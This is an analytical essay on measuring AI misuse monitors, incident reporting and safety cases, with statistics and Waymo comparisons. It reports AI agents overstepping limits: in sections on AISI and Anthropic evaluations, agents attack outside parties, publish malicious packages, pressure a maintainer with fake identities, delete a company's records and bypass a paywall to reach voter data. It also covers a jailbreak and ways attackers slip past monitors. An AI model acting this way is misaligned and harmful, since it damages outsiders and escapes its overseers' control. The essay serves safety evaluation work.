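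A second, slower classifier can reduce the number of alarms that staff review, as in Anthropic's cascade. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and discards 98% of the false ones, staff receive about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. The system will miss a few more attacks, and the second classifier will remove fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Another remedy is to count flags per account instead of judging each exchange alone. In Anthropic's threat model, someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Suppose the monitor catches only 30% of that person's exchanges, each independently of the others. Over 20 exchanges, the chance of at least two flags is 99%. For an ordinary user with 20 exchanges, the chance of two false flags is about 1 in 21,000. If all 10 million exchanges came from such users, a two-flag rule would pick out about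 24 innocent people among 500,000.

In practice, flags on the same account are not independent. A biology teacher may set off the monitor every week, while an attacker with a good jailbreak may never set it off, or may spread the questions over 20 accounts. Counting flags by account still helps a lot against persistent attackers, but it does little against someone who needs only one answer.

### From a flag rate to a harm rate

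A developer may want to know how common harm is, and not only which exchanges to read. The flag rate f mixes true and false alarms just as a laboratory judge's verdicts do, so the developer can rearrange the formula for judges. If TPR is now the monitor's catch rate and FPR its false-flag rate, the true share of harmful exchanges is

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, f is 0.0509%, FPR is 0.05% and TPR is 90%. The formula gives 0.001%, or 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, which is correct.

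But the answer is right only because the example supplies the exact false-flag rate. Here is what the formula gives for the same flags if the developer's figure for that rate is slightly off:

| Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated harmful exchanges |
|---|---|
| 0.049% | 211 |
| 0.050% | 100 |
| 0.051% | −11 |

An error of one part in 50 in the false-flag rate is enough to double the estimate or make it negative. About 98% of the flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one large number from another of nearly the same size. Even if the developer knew the false-flag rate exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would give the estimate a 95% range of about −50 to 250. If there were 100,000 harmful exchanges, the same error in the false-flag rate would change the estimate by only about 0.1%.

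If staff read the flagged exchanges, the developer can estimate the number of harmful exchanges without knowing the false-flag rate. Suppose they find 90 harmful exchanges among the 5,090 flags. Dividing 90 by the catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 100. This estimate still depends on the catch rate being right. If the monitor really catches only 45%, the true number is 200, and nothing in the flagged exchanges would reveal the mistake.

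### Drift

Error rates measured in January may be wrong by June. Users make new kinds of requests, developers update the model, attackers learn, and reviewers change their standards. Engineers call such gradual changes drift.

Suppose the school year begins and chemistry homework raises the false-flag rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. The monitor produces about 6,090 flags instead of 5,090. A developer who still uses 0.05% in the formula will estimate about 1,200 harmful exchanges, a twelvefold rise, although the actual number has not changed.

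When the number of flags changes, a developer can find the cause by running two checks every week: rerunning the monitor on a fixed set of labelled exchanges to see whether the monitor has changed, and labelling a new sample of flags to see whether the traffic has changed. If the monitor gives the same results on the fixed set while false alarms rise, users' requests have probably changed. When engineers update the monitor, they can also run the old version alongside it for a while, so that they don't mistake a jump in flags caused by the update for a wave of attacks.

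Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved problems, and workshop participants said vendors release new features faster than they can adapt their monitoring. Anthropic expects its safeguards to become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt. It promises to reassess at least once a year whether they are sufficient, and to consider the same question before releasing a substantially different model.

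### A month without incidents

If ten people attack a system in a month and each has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that nobody does is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With only two attackers, the chance is 81%. If only half of all breaches are ever detected, there is a 60% chance that ten attacks produce no detected breach that month.

If the number of attacks were known, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the leak rate after a month with no leaks. The number is usually unknown, because the log labels only the attacks that the monitor detected. A fall in reported incidents could mean that the safeguards have improved, that attackers have moved to a competitor, or that the monitor has got worse.

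### Looking for what the monitor missed

Staff can find false negatives by reading a random sample of the exchanges that the monitor didn't flag, but the sample has to be very large when harmful exchanges are rare. In the example, ten of the almost 10 million unflagged exchanges are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing even one of them, and staff would have to read about 2.6 million for a 95% chance.

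Staff can find more missed cases by sampling mostly from exchanges that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose that there are 50,000 of these, and that they include eight of the ten missed cases. By reading 10,000 of them, staff would find 1.6 cases on average, and each would represent five. They should still read some exchanges with low scores, because the monitor may give a very good attack a very low score. Ordinary random audits work much better for common faults than for rare ones. If a refund agent gives 1% of customers the wrong amount, staff who read 300 of its letters will almost certainly find an error.

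A developer can also rescore old logs with a newer classifier. Suppose the new classifier flags 400 exchanges that the old one passed, and reviewers judge 12 of them harmful. The old classifier then missed at least 12 harmful exchanges, and possibly more, since the new one may miss some of the same ones. Anthropic's safety policy gives this kind of historical analysis, along with keeping the logs needed for it, as an example of monitoring.

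A developer can measure the monitor's catch rate directly by planting attacks, which means sending known attacks through accounts that look ordinary and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. The test should also follow the flagged attacks through review and response. If reviewers dismiss nine of the 45 as harmless, and nobody acts on six more within a week, the pipeline has stopped 30 of the 50 attacks, or 60%.

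Developers plant the kinds of attacks they already know, so attacks written by outsiders are a better test. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it planned to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty to see how well they identify people who get past the defences. Anthropic says one aim of its continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks is to test its monitoring systems. Bounty participants still differ from criminals, who have a reason to avoid notice.

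Outside reports can reveal attacks that nobody at the company had imagined. Customers will complain about failures that harm them, such as a refund sent to a stranger, but someone who gets forbidden help with a weapon will not report it. Reports of misuse therefore have to come from bounty hunters, other companies, the police or journalists. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops objected that incident data are "so dependent on news coverage", which favours unusual and dramatic cases. Whatever its source, each report lets the developer check whether the monitor had flagged the exchange.

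### Estimating the number nobody found

Those checks can be combined into an estimate of the total, with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, make a second catch, and see how many of the second catch have marks. For a monitor, the two catches are two separate channels of detection. If one channel finds n₁ harmful cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

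N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the monitor finds 60 harmful cases in three months, outsiders report 20, and 15 cases appear in both groups. The monitor caught 15 of the 20 reported cases, or 75%. If it catches 75% of all cases, the total is 80. The two channels have found 65 different cases, so about 15 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Allowing for chance in the 15 out of 20, the total could be anywhere from about 68 to 113.

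The method assumes that a case's chance of turning up in one channel doesn't depend on whether it turned up in the other. Shared blind spots violate that assumption. Suppose there are 160 cases. Eighty are in plain English, where the monitor catches 75% and outsiders notice 25%. The other 80 are in a language neither can read. The monitor still catches 60 cases, outsiders still notice 20, and 15 still turn up in both, so the formula still gives 80, half the true number. Shared blind spots are likely, because what is obvious to a classifier is often obvious to people too.

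The bias reverses when the channels look for different things. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports that the company sent to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against a list of known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material not on the list. The two groups are designed not to overlap, so the formula would divide by zero.

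Anthropic has a better pair of channels in Europe, where it uses both its own detection systems and reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). To apply the formula, an outsider would need the number of cases that appeared in both.

OpenAI has described a real example of overlap in its monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others as well. The formula would then imply that the monitor had missed nothing, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten interactions and the monitor flagged all ten, its catch rate would be at least 74%, at 95% confidence. With only three reports, the lower bound would fall to 37%. Employees also tend to notice blatant misbehaviour,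 which is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to catch.

### What developers publish

Unusually, OpenAI reports roughly how many coding sessions the same system monitored, which was tens of millions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, or at most about 1 in 10,000, and many of those came from red-teaming. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. This is useful evidence that misbehaviour the monitor can recognise is rare when OpenAI's own staff use the models. It doesn't cover the public, who use the models for other purposes and sometimes with worse intentions.

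The most regularly published figures are Anthropic's counts of banned accounts. They come from the July 2026 page, its earlier editions from January 2026 and August 2025, and an older page, *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

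The last figure is almost eight times the one before it. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few groups may have opened millions of accounts. Anthropic also bans people for using its products from unsupported countries, so a ban doesn't necessarily mean someone tried to do harm. The page doesn't include the number of users or exchanges. If the number of accounts had also grown eightfold, the rate of bans would have barely changed.

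Appeals provide limited evidence about wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which was 10.6% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans in that period. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 bans out of 36,000 appeals, or 4.2%. The share of bans that were wrongful in 2026 could be much higher than 0.4%, because most banned people never appeal. The 10.6% isn't a reliable estimate of that share either, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal than people who were wrongly banned.

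Threat reports cover far fewer cases in much more detail. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, traces how one network of accounts used ChatGPT to invent personas and automate its posting. Such a case proves that OpenAI can detect some operations, and other companies can learn from it what to look for. But even many such cases can't show what share of operations OpenAI finds, and a longer report next year could be the result of either more attackers or more investigators.

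Official guidance doesn't yet specify which numbers developers should publish. The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, keeps running, serves its users well, resists attack, obeys the law and benefits society. It lists problems more than it gives instructions. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for standards, and some said they didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly.

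### Counting miles and crashes

Monitoring can measure how often a system fails if someone counts both the failures and the exposure to them, which for driverless cars is miles driven. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse. This is another use of the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

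Measuring the death rate takes much longer than establishing an upper bound on it. After x deaths, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate in each direction. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.2)². At human drivers' death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

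Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost the smaller of those distances with paying service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Its published rates imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
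| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, but 58 were expected, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo got a clear result long before 8.8 billion miles because the difference is large and it counted events more common than deaths.

Waymo calculates the expected figures from police records for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The location matters a great deal, since human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix by this method. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still show a reduction in injury crashes,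 but it would be about 74% instead of 82%.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers first had to decide which crashes a person would have reported. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars would have been reported to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records would have made the cars look several times worse.

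Waymo's critics mostly dispute what the comparison covers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected their objections when Waymo had driven about 127 million miles. By then, its cars had been in two fatal crashes but weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this death rate is higher than the American average of one per 80 million miles or so. But at the average rate, a fleet driving that far would have two or more fatal crashes 47% of the time, so two crashes are hardly evidence in either direction. Raifman and Waymo both agreed that its cars hadn't driven enough to settle the matter. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

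Koopman also raised the problem of drift. Waymo keeps updating its software, and a record built up by old versions may not apply to the new one, so he proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update. This would work for common crashes. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo, at its present rate, about seven, so a dangerous update would soon show up. It would work less well for serious crashes, because human drivers would have only about two in that distance, and a new version no safer than they are would have a 12% chance of having none.

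Other objections concern remote staff, road types and access to data. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how often remote staff help the cars, because the crash record reflects the work of both. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had approved its remote assistance. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan noted that the cars had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and said that outsiders lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disputes the complaint about data. It quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who could think of no obvious data that Waymo should have released but hadn't, though he would like outsiders to do more of the analysis. Liu's point about slow streets limits the claim to the roads Waymo uses, but it doesn't undermine the comparison on those roads, because the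 human figures also exclude freeways.

It is debatable which human drivers robotaxis should be compared with. In July 2026, a study from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who are professionals. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported that the study found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times as high. That figure rested on three Waymo crashes, and chance variation in those three alone would allow a ratio from about 0.3 to 4.4. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging and still asks for a comparison with professional drivers, which is reasonable because a robotaxi often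 replaces one of them.

An AI developer couldn't simply copy Waymo's method. A serious crash leaves damaged vehicles and usually a police report, but successful misuse of a chatbot may leave no such evidence. A chatbot's past conversations are also a weaker guide to its future safety than a Waymo's past miles, because some users search for ways around the chatbot's safeguards, while other motorists aren't looking for ways to make a Waymo crash.

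Even for cars, the figures exist partly because one company chose to publish them. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company without mileage data.

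## Failures discovered in use

A single failure can settle some questions even when nobody can calculate a failure rate. Suppose the refund shop discovers one £180 refund that nobody approved. That refutes the owner's structural claim about refunds above £100, and the cause may reveal other problems. If a supplier's invoice triggered the refund, the threat model was incomplete, because it covered only customers' mail. If the payment went through a backup server where nobody had installed the £100 rule, the shop was using a configuration it hadn't tested.

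The shop still doesn't know how often this happens. Without a record of how many refunds the agent handled, it can't calculate a rate. Even if it knows this was the only such payment among 10,000 refunds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that one success in a test proves that a model has an ability, but that it's unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. An incident likewise proves that a failure is possible under the conditions in which it happened.

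### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models, the generally available Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, which was available to fewer customers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which get some help with cyberattacks in specific circumstances, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate and stop successful attacks.

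On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order didn't explain the government's concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

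The warning seems to have come from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Tom's Hardware attributes this claim to a person close to the White House who spoke to the news outlet Semafor. Amazon did not confirm it.

People disagreed about whether earlier testing had missed anything. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. She said Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it. She called this "the model working as intended", because defenders need help with repairs. On the government's side, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Lawfare also faults the company for dismissing the concern.

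Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a test on easy flaws can't show whether the technique would also get the model to help with hard ones.

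A tester could find out whether a jailbreak is universal or narrow by trying it on, say, 100 forbidden cyber tasks of varying difficulty. It would be universal if it worked on 95 of them and narrow if it worked on five. Running the same tasks on rival models would show whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything those models didn't. A narrow jailbreak can still be severe if one of the five tasks is dangerous enough.

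Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks, so finding one doesn't refute its claims, though it would refute a claim that the safeguards block every forbidden request. Part of the dispute was about how much protection such a model needs, which is a question of policy as well as evidence.

Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the Commerce Secretary confirmed that the government had relaxed its controls. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

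The 99% result covers one known technique, so it gives little information about new variants. A classifier that blocks this technique might also block programmers who are fixing their own code, and users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Comparing the old and new classifiers' flag rates on ordinary programming requests would help measure any increase in false positives.

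### Agents that acted outside a test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a failure with a clearer cause. In July 2026 the institute gave agents running on seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. A sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

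In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases because people were alert.

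AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such a monitor could have alerted them sooner.

No agent broke out of the sandbox, so the incident is consistent with the claim that the sandbox protected AISI's systems. But it shows that the threat model was incomplete, because AISI had not expected agents to use their permitted internet access against outsiders. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

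By AISI's published counts, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. If the runs were independent, so large a gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance. But one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The 21% may therefore represent only a few independent events. It also applies only to a hard and sometimes faulty task, with internet access and no classifiers. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

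The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had also begun to test for such attacks in simulations, and it reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Simulations can't harm outsiders, and researchers can repeat them often enough to measure a rate, but a model may behave differently when the targets are real.

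### An internet connection left open by mistake

Anthropic had a similar failure, caused by an unintended configuration. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises to test Claude models before release. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The exercises also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models.

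In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

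The last search was tested on the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and it found all of them. This suggests, at 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. If there were five more, a search with a 47% detection rate would miss all five only about 4% of the time. More than a handful of undiscovered incidents is therefore unlikely, unless they are harder to detect than the four known ones.

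The failure rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The smaller search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. The larger search found four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but 98% of the transcripts in the larger search showed no sign of internet access, so this failure could hardly have happened in them. A more useful denominator would be the number of cybersecurity runs in which someone had left the internet connected by mistake.

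Anthropic's earlier tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had both conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

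Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the permission check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. This is useful evidence about the products customers receive, but it comes from replaying actions the models had already taken. A persistent agent might have tried another route after a safeguard blocked the first.

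The company also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. Early incident reports are usually less reliable about why something happened than about what happened. In July the company said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard signs that the targets were real.

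### Wrong answers about voting

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. Before the November 2026 election, outside testers found countable errors in chatbots' election answers. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the test, which covered seven AI services, including Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and took its questions from the searches that Google suggests to its users.

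Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote contained an outdated or wrong fact. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Such errors appeared in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

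NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a dispute about which version of Claude these figures apply to. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, which other companies use to connect their software to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from the web version.

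The strength of that reply depends on how many answers the testers compared. Suppose they found errors in 33 of 100 answers from the developer interface and 30 of 100 from the website. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from an error rate 10 percentage points higher on the website to one 16 points lower. They would need about 1,800 answers from each to measure the difference to within three points.

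A similar dispute arose in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most of its testers judged about half of AI models' answers about elections inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces, so their results can't establish the error rate on a chat website that has extra safeguards. But Meta went too far in calling the analysis "meaningless", because voters may use products that companies build on those interfaces.

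The error rate for test questions also doesn't show how many voters received wrong information. In a one-week sample before the election, Anthropic found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's website and app were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was over 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If total use and the error rate had stayed the same, about ten times as many people would have received wrong answers on Election Day as on an average day in the sample week.

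Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. After the election, Anthropic said that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare. Anthropic's statement and the testers' figures could both be accurate, since an answer can state the wrong deadline and still link to the correct election office.

### Which failures come to light

Known incidents are a biased sample of failures. Suppose that in one year the refund agent sends 100 payments to the wrong people and reveals 100 customers' addresses to strangers. If customers report 60% of the missing payments but only 2% of the leaked addresses, the shop learns of 60 payments and two addresses. An owner who relied on complaints would think wrong payments were 30 times as common as leaks.

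Detection can also depend on an incidental detail. AISI's alarm went off because an agent sent data through an anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer.

News coverage adds another bias because it depends on an incident's subject as well as its severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes lesser incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach paid data. Two weeks later, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) covered what was probably one of these incidents. Anthropic had said they all had minimal real-world impact, but this one involved voter data and came to light days before an election.

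Companies that look hard for failures and publish them can appear less safe than companies that don't. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and reported four serious incidents, while a developer that never searched would have none to report. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would therefore partly reward not looking.

Incident reports are more useful when they include the information that readers need to allow for these biases:

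| What the report should include | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original claim or assumption, in its exact words | Decide whether the failure refutes it |
| The configuration, including which safeguards were switched on | Judge whether the failure could happen in the version they use |
| The number of failures and of comparable runs | Calculate a rate |
| When the failure began, and when and how someone noticed it | Judge the monitoring and look for cases it would miss |
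| The earlier tests that covered similar behaviour | Find the gap in those tests |
| The repairs, and the results of new tests | Check whether the repairs work |
| Remaining doubts and later corrections | Avoid relying on an explanation that has changed |

Publishing every detail of a failure can do harm. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but a developer can usually publish the number of runs, the safeguards in use and the time to detection without identifying anyone.

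## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out a developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to release, so that other people can check each step. The evidence may include the hours a red team spent on the system, the flag rate from a shadow deployment, a monitor's catch rate and records of past incidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and that engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

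*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer knows that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm added by the assistant within a chosen limit. The attacker in the threat model is a novice with less than $30,000 who would need weeks or months to cause large-scale harm.

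### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers what someone misusing the model would need to know. Red teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The developer then plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, with one curve for each red teamer.

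Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 gives a rough idea of such a curve. The company estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one. A curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply suggests that the attacker found one method that works on almost every request, while a slow, steady climb suggests that each request needed its own method.

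The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer bans nobody. The software notifies red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the hours needed to get a new one to their total. A second red team measures those hours by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

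A developer can also test patching separately. When a red teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes many variations of it and gives each to a different person, so one discovery provides many trials of how well patching works.

An uplift model turns the delay into expected harm. It needs the number of attempts per year, a, and the average damage from a successful one, D. It also needs the chance of success after t weeks of work, p(t), and the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, f(t). The expected harm per year is

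R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. Safeguards enter the formula as added time. If an attacker needs r requests for a stage and would make Q of them a week, the stage takes r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

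### A worked example

Suppose an attack needs answers to 60 requests. With an unguarded assistant, an attacker makes three requests a week and finishes in 20 weeks. With no assistant, the work takes 52 weeks. Red teamers need 320 hours on average to get all 60 answers, and the ban test adds 80 hours. The safeguards therefore delay an attacker who works 20 hours a week by 20 weeks, for a total of 40 weeks.

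Suppose also that 100 people start each year, that a tenth of those who finish succeed, and that each success does £100 million of damage. If everyone finished, the expected harm would be £1 billion a year. But most people give up before finishing. If the time they work before giving up follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 weeks, the share still working after t weeks is e^(−t/10).

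| | Weeks needed | Share who last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 52 | 0.55% | £5.5 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 13.5% | £135 million |
| Guarded assistant | 40 | 1.8% | £18.3 million |

The guarded assistant adds about £13 million a year. If the developer has set a limit of £20 million, the release can go ahead.

The red team's work affects only the 40 weeks in the last row. It provides no information about how soon real attackers give up, which the developer has to guess. Here is what happens if only that guess changes:

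| Average patience | No assistant | Guarded assistant | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | £0.03 million | £0.3 million | £0.3 million |
| 10 weeks | £5.5 million | £18.3 million | £12.8 million |
| 15 weeks | £31.2 million | £69.5 million | £38.3 million |
| 20 weeks | £74.3 million | £135.3 million | £61.1 million |

A fourfold change in the guess for how long would-be attackers persist, on average, before giving up changes the answer about 200-fold. The added harm passes £20 million when that average reaches about 11.5 weeks, so the decision depends on whether it is 10 weeks or 12, and I doubt anyone could tell which.

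The average delay can also be misleading. Suppose the safeguards delay half of attackers by 10 weeks and the other half by 30. The average is still 20 weeks, but the added harm rises from £13 million to £23 million because the attackers delayed by only 10 weeks are far more likely to finish. This is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each red teamer.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the assistant affects harm only by changing how long an attack takes. If the assistant also made completed attempts more likely to succeed, or encouraged more people to try, the model would understate the harm.

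### Testing after release

The safety case continues after the developer releases the assistant. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team keeps attacking the live system and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker might. If the estimated harm is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The one-month response time is arbitrary, but the researchers check it with a simulation in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly removes all protection. With the example settings, harm took three months to exceed the limit, so a response within one month would be fast enough.

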